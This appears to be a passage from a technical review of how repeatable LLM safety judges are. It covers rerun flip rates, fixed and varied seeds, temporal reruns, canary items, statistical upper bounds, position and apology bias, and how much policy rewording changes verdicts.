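Above temperature 0, the flip rate depends heavily on whether the seed is fixed or varied between reruns. Suppose a judge gives "safe" a probability of 73% on some item. If the seed is fixed and the probabilities don't change, every rerun returns the same label. If each rerun uses a new seed, two reruns disagree 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27), even though the judge is equally uncertain about the item. A fixed-seed rerun measures only noise from the serving system, while a varied-seed rerun also includes sampling noise. Finding no flips with a fixed seed therefore doesn't show that the labels would be stable with other seeds.

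Schroeder and Wood-Doughty examined the effect of such "fixed randomness" early on, in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024). They collected judgments at five temperatures, from 1.0 down to the smallest positive value the software could handle, since the sampling formula divides by the temperature and so can't use zero. The answers came from small open models of that time, such as LLaMA-3-8B and Falcon-7b. Current judges are very different models, so the work is now of historical interest.

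*Jagged Judges* (2026) uses "seed injection" in a different sense. It adds a 64-character random string to the judge's system prompt, tells the judge to ignore it, and decodes greedily. Using a new string on each trial varies the output about as much as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Any change of verdict is a fault, since the string has no bearing on the answer being judged. But the prompt changes on every trial, so the test measures sensitivity to irrelevant text. A judge could do badly on it and still return the same label every time for an unchanged prompt.

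Vishnubhotla and colleagues likewise measured self-consistency across different inputs. They used translations and, for 300 of the English pairs, ten rewordings of the response that changed its tone or length but not its substance. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with itself across languages only 80% of the time on the safety of financial and similar advice. The judges ran at their default temperatures, so sampling noise accounts for some of that disagreement, and rerunning them on the unchanged English text would measure how much.

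### Local judges with a fixed seed

None of these studies clearly measures a locally served judge rerun with a fixed seed. Norman and colleagues include several open-weight judges, such as Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, but ran them through Fireworks, a hosting company. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also include open-weight judges, and none of Mixtral 8x7B's votes changed. In their appendix on the reruns, they don't report the number of passes, the seed, or whose machines ran the open-weight judges. Mixtral's result is encouraging for anyone who wants to run that model locally, but it isn't a test of a local setup.

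Labels may change on an identical rerun even when a paper reports that its judge ran deterministically, with greedy decoding and seed 42. Larsen checked whether outputs repeated for the models tested in his refusal experiments, which ran in batches on vLLM. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B produced identical text across seeds for only 17.6% of prompts. Much of that variation might leave a label unchanged, as most of the wording changes did in Rane's restarts.

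The table lists the hosted judges alongside the closest local measurements, in which the models were answering prompts rather than judging. A dash means the description of the reruns gives no value.

| Study | Model and serving | Items and passes | Temperature | Seed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamba | Judge, hosted | borderline items, 20 passes | 1.0 (default) | not set | up to about 50% disagreement on one item |
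| Tamba | Judges, hosted | 7 borderline items, repeated | greedy (top-k 1) | – | 1 or 2 items changed |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini as judge, hosted | 29 pairs, 50 passes at 1 and 10 at 0 | 1 and 0 | – | 13.3% and 2.8% of verdicts outside the majority |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4.1-mini as judge, hosted | 29 pairs, 50 passes at 1 and 10 at 0 | 1 and 0 | – | 13.9% and 7.9% of verdicts outside the majority |
| Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant | 5 GPT and Claude judges, hosted | safety pairs, repeated | 0 | – | 0.1% to 5.7% of votes changed |
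| Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant | 6 Llama, Command R and Mistral judges, serving not given | safety pairs, repeated | 0 | – | 0.0% to 4.2% of votes changed |
| Norman and colleagues | 17 judges, hosted | MT-Bench and JudgeBench pairs, 3 to 5 passes | 0 | – | alpha of 0.84 to 0.99 |
| No study above | Judge, local | – | any | fixed | no measurement |
| Rane | Qwen3 4B answering questions, local | 3,380 questions, 3 passes | greedy | no effect | 1.38% of grades changed, none with batch-invariant kernels |
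| Larsen | Qwen 2.5 7B answering harmful requests, vLLM | harmful requests, 5 passes | 0 | varied | identical text for 17.6% of prompts |

The results column mixes several measures, and the items range from deliberately borderline to ordinary, so the table can't be used to rank the judges. It doesn't include a local judge on standard kernels, but the other results suggest that such a judge probably changes its label on a small share of items, as Rane's model did. Checking this takes one extra pass over the saved items. If 1,000 typical items show no changes, the true rate of label changes is very likely below 0.3%.

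### Flips gather on borderline items

If a judge labels an item "unsafe" with probability *p*, two independent passes disagree with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose a judge chooses between two labels and gives one of them with probability *p*, independently on each run. The chance that an identical rerun changes the label is 50% when *p* is 0.5, 18% when it is 0.9 and 2% when it is 0.99. A few unstable items can therefore produce most of the changes. For example, if the judge gives its more likely label 99% of the time on 900 responses and 70% of the time on another 100, a rerun would change about 60 labels, and about 42 of them would be among those 100 responses.

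Flips are similarly concentrated in Yagubyan's results. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight of the 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini never did on ten, even at temperature 1. The median flip rates were 4% and 6%, far below the averages. Fifteen questions, with an average flip rate of 23.6%, produced about 90% of all the flips. Yagubyan sorted the questions by flip rate, so this grouping doesn't show what makes a question unstable. The judges also gave each answer a separate score, and many of the questions with high flip rates had answers with nearly equal scores, which is better evidence of the cause.

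Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also attribute their flips to near-ties between the two choices. They add that such flips may be harmless, since the judge may simply rate both answers as about equally safe. This is reasonable for comparisons, but less so when the judge labels one answer at a time. An answer halfway between safe and unsafe may contain real help with something harmful, and the benchmark counts it as either fully safe or fully unsafe.

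Harder material also lowers repeatability. In tests by Norman and colleagues, alpha was lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench for 14 of 17 judges. GLM-5's alpha fell from 0.934 to 0.840. Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 0.958 to 0.974, perhaps because the JudgeBench problems were easy for it, as it picked the correct answer on about 96% of them. The two benchmarks use different label sets, which affects alpha, but the simpler agreement figures fell as well.

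An item can be borderline for one judge and clear for another. On Yagubyan's reasoning questions, GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 11% and GPT-4.1-mini 32%. On the ethics questions, of which there were only two, the rates were 0% and 27%. A judge's consistency can also vary with the kind of content. In the data of Vishnubhotla and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini at its default temperature gave the same safety label to financial and similar advice every time in all six languages. On prompts about violence and other overt harms, its agreement was 85%. Sampling at a high temperature doesn't produce flips when one label has nearly all the probability, so a flip rate measured on one benchmark doesn't apply to another with more partial refusals or hedged answers.

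Sometimes a case is borderline because the rubric doesn't cover it. On the Thai bar exam, Akarajaradwong and colleagues found three essays that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, a case the official grading rules don't address. One examiner gave the essays 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. These were human examiners, not reruns of an LLM judge, but a safety rubric that doesn't say how to treat a warning followed by partial instructions has the same kind of gap. Rewriting the rubric to cover the case may improve stability more than lowering the temperature.

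Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments also helps, up to a point. In Yagubyan's data, one trial matched the majority of 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Three trials raised this to 90% and eleven to 95%. On the 15 unstable questions, it took 15 trials to reach 90%, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%. When an item's labels split nearly evenly, there is no stable majority, and reporting the split is more honest than reporting a single label.

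### What high repeatability leaves untested

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, and also the most biased by position. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge that responded only to content would pick the first-placed answer half the time, apart from ties. They define position bias as the distance from that half:

position bias = |*P*(first answer wins) − 0.5|

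Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.992 across reruns on MT-Bench, but it also had a position bias of 0.192, which means one of the two positions won about 69% of the time. On JudgeBench its alpha was 0.979, but swapping the two answers changed 37% of its verdicts, and its kappa against the correct answers was only 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

Answer order can't affect a safety judge that labels single answers, but other irrelevant features can sway it just as consistently. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an apology to the start of a copy of an answer and asked the judge which of the two was safer. In one example, the answer is a set of tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory, and the copy opens with "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" before giving the same tweets. The right verdict is a tie. Mixtral 8x7B changed no votes on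 a rerun but favoured the apologetic copy by a net 40 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku changed 0.9% of its votes and favoured the apologetic copy by 67 points.

Each of the 11 judges repeated at least 94% of its votes when rerun, but the judges matched the majority of three human annotators on only 62% to 71% of pairs.

A judge can also be repeatable because it uses only a few of the available scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 Thai essays either 3.5 or 7.5, although the rules allowed half-point steps from 0 to 10. With only two scores, a small numerical disturbance rarely changes the result, but the judge can't distinguish a weak pass from a strong one.

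Norman and colleagues therefore advise evaluators whose judge scores above 0.95 on rerun agreement to check that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable. If the judge labels single answers, evaluators can easily run the apology test instead, by adding the apology sentence to harmful answers the judge has already labelled unsafe and counting how many it now labels safe.

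## What rerunning the same judge at a later date measures

In a temporal-rerun arm, the same judge labels the same saved items again after a delay, such as three months. This measures whether its labels change over a period in which the provider may have updated its servers or the evaluator may have upgraded a library. A rerun on the same afternoon only measures how much the labels vary when nobody has changed anything.

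### Four passes over the same items

Suppose an evaluator saves every prompt and response, the judge prompt and the settings in March, then runs the judge over the items twice. In June, the evaluator runs it twice more with the same inputs and settings. Disagreement between two passes in the same month estimates rerun noise. Disagreement between a March pass and a June pass also includes the effect of whatever else changed in between.

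The two can be separated exactly. If the judge labels an item "unsafe" with probability *p* in March and *q* in June, two March passes disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), two June passes with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and a March pass and a June pass with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the two same-month rates from the cross-month rate leaves

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) − [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] = (*p* − *q*)²

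This excess, averaged over all items, is the mean squared change in the judge's labelling probabilities. It is zero if the judge did not change.

Making only one pass in June saves money but can hide a large change. For example, a judge might call an item unsafe 50% of the time in March and 90% of the time in June. Two March passes would disagree 50% of the time, and so would a March pass and a June pass, so comparing only those two rates would show no change. Two June passes would disagree only 18% of the time, which makes the average same-month disagreement 34%. The disagreement between March and June is 16 points higher than that average, which is the square of the 40-point change (0.4² = 0.16).

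The excess disagreement grows with the square of the change in an item's label probability, so labels that reverse completely account for most of it and small shifts add little. If 100 borderline items go from a 50% to a 60% chance of an unsafe label, the judge will call about ten more of them unsafe, but the cross-month comparison will show only about one extra disagreement. Evaluators therefore need to compare the unsafe rates as well as count the flips.

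In a hypothetical study, a judge labels the same 1,000 items twice in March and twice in June. The two March passes disagree on 28 items, the two June passes on 32, and a March and a June pass on 50. The disagreement between months therefore exceeds the average within a month by 20 items, or 2%. This excess could come from 20 items whose labels reversed completely, or from 80 items whose probability of being labeled unsafe moved by 50 percentage points. The individual labels help distinguish these cases, because a reversed item would have, for example, two safe labels in March and two unsafe labels in June.

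Other users' requests affect a hosted judge's numbers, and passes made minutes apart run under a similar load. If the June passes happen at a busier hour, ordinary noise can look like a lasting change. Spreading each month's passes over several hours reduces that risk. Response caching causes a similar error because stored replies make same-month passes agree perfectly, so all the noise between months counts as change.

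### Unstable labels and consistent changes

An item's label can also differ from the original in every later pass, which is a different finding from a label that keeps changing. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found both patterns by repeating old evaluations of AI coding agents. In these evaluations, an agent writes a patch (a change to a program), and automatic tests decide whether the patch solves the task. The rates below are therefore not flip rates for LLM judges.

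The patches came from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that modifies its own coding agent and scores each new version on a set of software tasks. Ding and colleagues reran the tests for 1,929 archived evaluations six times each, three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of one core. Two evaluations, both on the same task, had verdicts that varied between reruns. Another 23 (1.19%) had the same verdict in all six reruns, but it was the opposite of the archived one.

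Chance is unlikely to explain the 23 evaluations whose archived verdict contradicts six unanimous reruns. If a verdict comes out as "solved" with probability *p* on every run, the three full-speed reruns split with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*), and the archived verdict contradicts six unanimous reruns with probability *p*(1 − *p*)[*p*⁵ + (1 − *p*)⁵]. The bracket is never more than 1, so a split is at least three times as likely. If chance had produced the 23, we would also expect about 70 evaluations whose full-speed reruns split, but there were two.

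Sixteen of the 23 have a known explanation. Nine belong to two tasks whose tests fetch a web address, which failed because Ding and colleagues ran the replay without a network connection. Seven followed a change to the list of tests a patch must pass. The remaining seven, all on one task from the Django web framework, have no known cause, and they disappeared when the same patches ran on a second machine. Six reruns on the first machine had agreed with each other, but they showed only that the verdict was different on that machine.

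If a judge changes an item's label from safe to unsafe in every June pass, someone may have edited the rubric, or the serving software may differ. The evaluator has to rule out causes like these before calling the change drift. Ding and colleagues use "drift" more loosely, for any evaluation whose archived verdict differs from the majority of its reruns.

They also checked the grading step separately by applying the grading rules to the archived test logs without running any patch. This reproduced 5,999 of 6,006 verdicts, and all seven exceptions were on a task whose list of required tests had changed. Similarly, an evaluator who keeps a judge's raw replies can run the current parser over them before paying for a new pass, and attribute any changed labels to the parser.

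The changed verdicts did not affect which agent ranked first. The best version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, and rerun instability narrowed that gap by at most one task. Ding and colleagues knew the size of the gap before they started, and they point out that their result doesn't show what would happen in a close contest.

### What a later rerun of a local judge confirms

The weights of a locally served judge can't drift, because they are stored in a file that nobody edits. If repeated runs in March give identical labels, getting the same labels again in June confirms that the weights, chat template and software haven't changed, or at least not enough to change a label. The June rerun is worth doing because someone may have updated a library or moved the judge to another GPU without recording it.

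Rebuilding a software environment from its recipe may not reproduce the original's results. When Ding and colleagues switched to rebuilt software images (packaged copies of the operating system and libraries in which the tests run), the majority verdict changed for 16 of the 1,929 evaluations, or 0.83%. They did not isolate the causes. Anyone evaluating a local judge should therefore archive the original image along with the weights.

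With a local judge, you can also compare token scores, which are a much more sensitive check than labels. In an unchanged setup with batch-invariant kernels, the scores should repeat to the last digit. Any difference means something in the system has changed, even if all the labels are the same.

Rerunning a local judge with frozen weights does not estimate how a hosted judge would drift, because hosted drift comes from changes the provider makes. A year of identical labels from a local copy of Llama gives no information about how often a company updates the model behind an alias.

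### How much a rerun without flips proves

If a share *f* of the items in a population would flip on a rerun, then *n* independently sampled items all keep their labels with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *f* that brings this probability down to 5%:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of 300 labels flip on the rerun, the 95% upper bound on the flip rate is 0.99%. If the true rate were 1%, at least one label would flip in about 95% of such studies.

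| Independent items, none flipped | Upper bound on the flip rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 99 | 2.98% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

Running a deterministic judge ten times over 300 items produces 3,000 labels, but they do not justify the bound in the last row. Nine of the ten passes only repeat the first, so the study still has 300 observations. Extra passes with a noisy hosted judge do show how often each sampled item's label changes. They still do not justify the bound, because it applies to items outside the sample and the extra passes add no new items.

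The number of independent observations can also be smaller than the number of items. In another experiment, Ding and colleagues tested whether a grading program would reject previously accepted patches if it lost its internet connection. It rejected none of 281, but losing the connection changed the test conditions for only 59 of them, all written in Go. Zero rejections in 59 gives an upper bound of 4.95% on the rejection rate. Those 59 patches came from only 25 tasks, and counting tasks instead of patches raises the bound to 11.3%. They had hoped to determine whether the rate was below 3%, which would have taken 99 independent patches.

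A safety benchmark that includes ten answers to each prompt, or several rewordings of one request, has fewer independent observations than items, just as the 59 Go patches came from only 25 tasks. Plain refusals also add little evidence, because almost any judge labels them the same way every time. They resemble the 222 patches whose test conditions never changed. If only 15 of 300 items are borderline and no labels flip, the flip rate for borderline items could still be as high as 18%.

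The bound also holds only for the serving conditions under which it was measured. If a judge's labels never flipped when it processed one request at a time, some may flip when it processes 32 requests together, unless its kernels are batch-invariant.

### Finding fragile labels that a rerun misses

A deterministic judge returns the same label every time, even for an item it nearly labelled the other way. To find such items, the evaluator can look at the scores behind the label or test whether a small change to the input changes the label.

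The score to look at is the margin, the gap between the scores of the two label tokens. With two possible labels and a margin of *m*, the leading label has probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*m*))

at temperature 1. A margin of 0.1 gives 52.5% and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Greedy decoding produces a perfectly repeatable label in both cases, but a small change in software could easily reverse the first. Margins also help in a temporal-rerun arm. If they shrink on hundreds of items between March and June, the judge's setup has changed, even if no label has flipped yet.

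This works best when the label is the first token the judge writes. *Jagged Judges* notes that reasoning models generate reasoning before they answer, and that many providers no longer reveal token probabilities, partly because outsiders could use them to copy a model. After a long rationale, the margin at the label can also be misleadingly wide, because it measures how firmly the label follows from that rationale. A slightly different rationale might have led to the other label.

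Disturbing the input requires no access to scores, so it also works with hosted judges. *Jagged Judges* does this with random strings that the judge is told to ignore. It made ten passes with a new string each time and ten with the prompt unchanged, and compared each verdict with the judge's initial verdict on the same item. It used random strings instead of paraphrases because, in safety work, a small change in a policy's wording can legitimately change whether an answer violates it.

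| Judge | Verdicts changed, identical prompt | Verdicts changed, random string added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Grok-4.1 | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5 | 4.6% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.4% | 7.0% |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | 11.7% | 11.8% |

The strings nearly tripled the rate of changed verdicts for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, so identical reruns had missed most of its sensitivity. They made almost no difference for Grok-4.1 Reasoning, which changed more than a tenth of its verdicts even without them.

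The rates are probably higher than an ordinary benchmark would give, because the study mostly selected items on which judges were likely to be uncertain. It also requested temperature 0 only from models that accept it, so sampling may account for part of the middle column. But half the tasks used a five-point scale, on which the study counted only changes of at least two points.

If a local judge's labels never flip on rerun, the strings can still show which labels to distrust, such as one that changes under four of ten strings. When several judges label the items anyway, their disagreement is a guide that needs no extra runs. *Jagged Judges* found that, among signals available from a single pass, the size of the majority among its nine judges best predicted which verdicts would change in its tests. Most of those tests pressed the judge to reconsider.

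### Canary items and hosted judges

Canary items are a small fixed set that an evaluator sends to a judge on a schedule to detect changes in the judge. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used them in an audit of 12 hosted judges that scored student essays in Portuguese and English. Sunkavalli wrote down the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data, and set aside 12 essays as canaries. Each judge was to score them at temperature 0 at the start of data collection, at the day boundary and at the end, for 432 attempted calls in total. If a judge's canary scores shifted, the rules required Sunkavalli to stop and discard the affected data.

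The canaries detected an outage. Between the Portuguese and English parts of the study, the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 as a "legacy" model, and all 12 canary requests to it failed. Sunkavalli kept the model's Portuguese scores, but the canaries had checked them less thoroughly than the schedule suggests. The model completed only one canary sweep, 2.8 minutes before it scored its last Portuguese essay, so the canaries can't show whether it scored the same way at the start of the Portuguese part.

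Twelve canaries are also too few to detect a modest shift. Sunkavalli used the audit's five pairs of older and newer models to test how many fixed essays a monitor needs. With 20 essays, a paired t-test (which compares the two scores of each essay) detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, an average drop of 19 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000, took about 100 essays to detect. The score changes of individual essays had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair. With that much spread, a shift must be at least 40 to 90 points for 12 essays to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

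Running the canaries at temperature 0 makes a real shift easier to see because it removes random sampling. In the main study, where the judges ran at temperature 0.7, sampling accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores. Using temperature 0 loses little realism, since the average score was within 9 points of the average at 0.7 for all 11 judges that Sunkavalli compared.

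The audit also tested a hypothesis that a version update would shift a judge's severity (how high or low it scores overall) while its agreement with human scores stayed equivalent. It measured agreement with quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and counted a change of less than 0.02 as equivalent. The hypothesis was called "silent drift", though that name could suggest a judge changing behind an unchanged model name.

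The data refuted the hypothesis. Severity shifted by 19 to 133 points in all five pairs, towards higher scores in some and lower scores in others. But agreement failed the equivalence test in every pair. It clearly changed in four of them, and the result for the fifth, from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, was inconclusive.

All five pairs compare models with different names, so this result doesn't show whether a hosted judge changes while its name stays the same. Only the canary sweeps address that question, and they covered too short a period to reveal a change that takes months. Sunkavalli adds that each pair combines a change of weights with possible changes in the provider's serving software, and that separating the two would require pinned open-weight models.

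Scale, which supplies data and evaluations for AI systems, describes much larger swings in a blog post. It used LLM judges to evaluate a chatbot for students, for example on whether it avoided giving direct answers and stayed on topic. Metrics from the same test changed by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Scale suggests that providers keep adjusting their models, and also blames batching in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only some parts of the network. Scale says that other users' requests can influence which parts handle a query.

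The post reports no same-day repeat, so the swings could be ordinary rerun noise that would also have appeared within an hour. It also doesn't report whether the judge scored the same chatbot answers each day. If the chatbot wrote new answers every day, some of the variation came from the answers.

Scale's remedy offers a clue. It replaced the single judge with three, each with a slightly different wording of the same prompt, and combining their outputs cut the variance by at least half. If a share *s* of a judge's variance is common to all three, averaging them leaves

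*s* + (1 − *s*) / 3

of the original variance. For that to be one half or less, *s* can be at most a quarter. A provider's update would probably push all three judges in the same direction, so most of the day-to-day variation looks more like independent noise than drift. This assumes that Scale averages the outputs, that its judges are about equally noisy, and that "variance" has its statistical meaning.

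Agreement between different judges can't replace a later pass. Kadadekar's self-published synthesis, *Measurement-Validity Substrate and the Inference-Flag Safety Null Line (TR144–TR149 + TR152)*, describes the Judge Triangulation Protocol from technical report TR148. The protocol uses the agreement between two judges to decide whether one judge is enough. But two judges could agree as well in June as they did in March even if both had become stricter.

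### Rejudging saved answers and generating new ones

A temporal-rerun arm uses frozen items, so it can't show how the tested model would answer if asked again. The reruns in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* show how much that can matter. The study compared a small reasoning model with three versions given extra safety training. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, graded one set of saved answers five times, and 98.67% of the judgments were unanimous. That figure and the average share of minority votes imply that 19 of the 1,433 judgments were split, 13 of them four to one and six three to two. Two single passes would therefore disagree on about 0.6% of judgments.

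Generating the answers again had a much larger effect than regrading them. The study ran the same model files twice with greedy decoding. For the version trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, the unsafe rate was 3 percentage points above the original model's in the first run and 5.5 points below it in the second, a change of 8.5 points. Taking the majority of five gradings in the second run changed the difference by one point, to 4.5 points below.

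A fivefold majority vote could easily have made the 4.5-point improvement look reliable. In the study's main test, which generated eight answers per prompt at temperature 0.6, the GRPO version was 0.2 points below the original, with a 95% interval from 1.9 points below to 1.6 above.

The study gives a formula that explains why regrading is no substitute for regenerating. If the tested model answers prompt *i* unsafely with probability *p*ᵢ, and the evaluator generates *K* answers to each prompt, then the share of unsafe answers per prompt has variance

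Var(*p*ᵢ) + average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / *K*

Generating more answers per prompt shrinks the second term. The first term reflects real differences between prompts, and only sampling more prompts reduces its effect on the overall unsafe rate. Grading one saved answer five times reduces only the judge's own noise, which was already very small in this study.

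## How rerun noise limits the reading of a verdict shift

If an evaluator rewrites the judge's safety policy, has the judge relabel 500 saved responses and finds that 60 labels changed, some of those 60 would have changed under the old policy too, because judges can change labels on an identical rerun. An evaluator who replaces the judge, or repeats the labelling three months later, has the same problem. To estimate the effect of the change, the evaluator has to subtract this rerun noise, and the estimate depends on whether they measured the noise before the change, after it, or both.

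### Subtracting the noise of both conditions

The comparison of March and June passes works for any change between two conditions. Let *p* be the probability that the judge labels an item unsafe before the change, and *q* the probability after it. If one pass before the change and one after it are independent, they disagree with probability *p* + *q* − 2*pq*. Subtracting the mean of the two rerun rates, 2*p*(1 − *p*) and 2*q*(1 − *q*), from this probability again leaves (*p* − *q*)². With three or more labels, such as REFUSE, PARTIAL and COMPLY, the subtraction leaves half the sum of the squared changes in the label probabilities.

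An evaluator who reruns only the original condition can subtract only the first rerun rate. That leaves

(*p* + *q* − 2*pq*) − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = (*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*)

The result is negative whenever the change makes an item's more likely label even more likely. It is zero for any item that started at 50%, however far it then moved.

| Chance of "unsafe" before | Chance after | Expected disagreement | Minus the mean of both rerun rates | Minus the first rerun rate only |
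|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| 20% | 0% | 20% | 4% | −12% |
| 40% | 60% | 52% | 4% | 4% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 16% | 0% |

The probability changes by 20 points in each of the first three rows. The two-sided subtraction gives 4% in all three, while the one-sided version ranges from −12% to 20%. The first two rows have the same pair of conditions in opposite order, so the one-sided result depends on which policy the evaluator treats as the original.

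### How many items changed

In the earlier example, 60 of the 500 responses (12%) changed labels. If two passes under the old policy disagree on 25 items (5%), and two passes under the new policy also disagree on 25, the excess is 35 items (7%), so the squared changes in probability add up to 35. No item can contribute more than 1, so the new policy affected at least 35 items. If each affected item's probability had changed by 0.5, each would contribute 0.25, and the total of 35 would require 140 items.

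However, the rerun rates rule out that second case. An item that moves by 50 percentage points produces the fewest rerun flips when it is fully settled in one condition and at 50% in the other, and even then it adds 0.25 flips to the average of the two rerun counts. So 140 such items would produce at least 35 flips per rerun on average, but the evaluator saw 25. If every affected item moved by the same amount, at most about 100 items could have moved, each by about 58 points. Many more items could have moved by a point or two, because small changes add almost nothing to the excess.

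### A test of policy wording

Weng and colleagues use the one-sided subtraction in their study of safety policies. They gave judges records of AI agents' actions and tested whether rewording the policy changed the verdicts. Three of their rewrites kept the meaning. One changed the syntax, one substituted synonyms, and one moved exceptions from inside a rule to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each of these rewrites preserved the policy on six points, such as its scope and its default verdict. Weng and colleagues reran the judges only with the original policy and ran them once per item with each rewrite. They call the result of the subtraction the excess flip rate.

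Before collecting data, Weng and colleagues set 5% as the smallest excess that would matter in practice. They also tested whether each excess was above zero. They calculated that, for a judge with 5% rerun noise, detecting an excess of 5 points takes about 185 items and detecting one of 3 points takes 477.

| Judge | Items | Rerun noise | Excess, three equivalent rewrites | Excess, exceptions moved |
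|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 200 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 245 | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

The pooled excess was statistically above zero for Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini, but only Gemini's passed the 5% threshold. When only the exceptions moved, all three passed it, with an excess larger than the pooled figure for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek and slightly smaller for Gemini. In one case, an agent had republished an article from a public health website. DeepSeek labelled this safe in all three reruns, as the human annotators had. It labelled the same record unsafe, citing copyright, both after the synonyms changed and after the exceptions moved to the front.

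Switching from a strict to a lenient version of the policy changed between 32% and 71% of the four smaller judges' verdicts, and all but one of the 398 changes went from unsafe to safe. So both the policy's content and its layout affect their verdicts.

The one-sided excess equals the full change in probability when the judge always gives an item the same label under the original policy (*p* is 0 or 1), but it is close to zero when *p* is near 50%. The measure therefore gives more weight to a wording effect in a steady judge like Claude Haiku than to an equal effect on GPT-5.4-mini's borderline items. This can explain only part of GPT-5.4-mini's low score, since a noise rate of 6.8% over three passes means the judge gave mixed labels on about one item in ten. Under a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini had both the highest noise (8.0%) and the highest excess (6.1%).

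Negative values are a clearer sign of trouble, because a mean squared change can't be negative. On 200 items from one of the two benchmarks, GPT-5.4-mini's excess was −2.9%, with a 95% interval from −5.0% to −0.7%. Weng and colleagues attribute this to the judge's higher noise on that benchmark, but noise alone, however high, gives an expected excess of zero when *p* equals *q*. The excess may be negative because the rewrites made the judge more decisive, as in the second row of the probability table.

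Another possible cause is the reference label. The study takes the majority of the three reruns as an item's "anchor" verdict. If it counted flips against that anchor, it compared a single pass with a majority vote, which varies less. Suppose an item has a 10% chance of an unsafe label and the rewrite doesn't affect it. Two single passes would disagree 18% of the time, but a single pass and a majority of three would disagree 12% of the time, so the excess for that item would be −6 percentage points.

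The study's appendix is also inconsistent about randomness. It defines the flip rate using the same random draw for both policies, but its proof that the estimate is unbiased requires independent draws. With a shared draw, an unaffected item would never flip, and subtracting the rerun rate would again give a negative number. Evaluators don't control the numerical noise of a hosted judge at temperature 0, so independence is the more realistic assumption.

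A follow-up with six reruns per item doesn't settle these points, because all the extra passes used the original policy. They improve the estimate of *p* but can't be used to estimate the noise under the rewrites. Running each rewrite twice would have made that possible. Weng and colleagues suspected that the hosted models had changed since the original experiment, so they also collected a new set of three reruns as a time-matched control. Going from three reruns to six changed the noise estimates by at most 0.4 points and the pooled excess by at most 0.8.

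In the control, with three reruns on both dates, Gemini's noise rose from 1.1% to 4.8% and its pooled excess fell from 7.6% to 3.2%. Switching from the strict to the lenient policy changed 32% of Claude Haiku's verdicts originally and 24% later. Rerun noise can't easily explain this difference of 16 items in 200, because Claude Haiku is such a steady judge, unless it was much noisier under those two policies. A provider update is a plausible cause, but the study doesn't compare the old and new labels item by item, and Gemini's many unreadable replies make its figures harder to interpret.

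### Rerunning every condition

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) reran both sides of each comparison. Yorke used 500 coding and mathematics prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark, each with one saved answer from GPT-4.1 mini and one from o3-mini. A pinned version of GPT-4.1 judged each pair at temperature 0, once in each order, and the average of the two verdicts decided whether the prompt counted as a win, a loss or a tie. Yorke tried eight sets of instructions, running the default three times and the other seven twice each, and completed all 17 runs on one day.

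Rerunning the judge with its default instructions changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts, and rerunning it with instructions to return only a label, without reasoning, changed the outcome on 5.6%. Outcomes differed between the two sets of instructions on 41.6% of prompts. Subtracting the mean of the two rerun rates from this difference leaves an excess of 28.2 points. Subtracting only the default rate leaves 20.5 points, and subtracting only the label-only rate leaves 36.0.

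For a smaller change, the choice of subtraction determines whether the excess is distinguishable from zero. Adding a sentence that described the prompts as coding tasks produced an excess of 3.8 points with the two-sided method (95% interval 1.8 to 6.0) and 2.1 points with the one-sided method (95% interval −0.2 to 4.5).

Yorke points out that a setup that is only more consistent also shows an excess. If a judge's label for an item used to vary between reruns and is now always "safe", the probability of that label has changed, so the excess correctly counts the item. But a positive excess doesn't establish that the judge has become stricter or more lenient overall.

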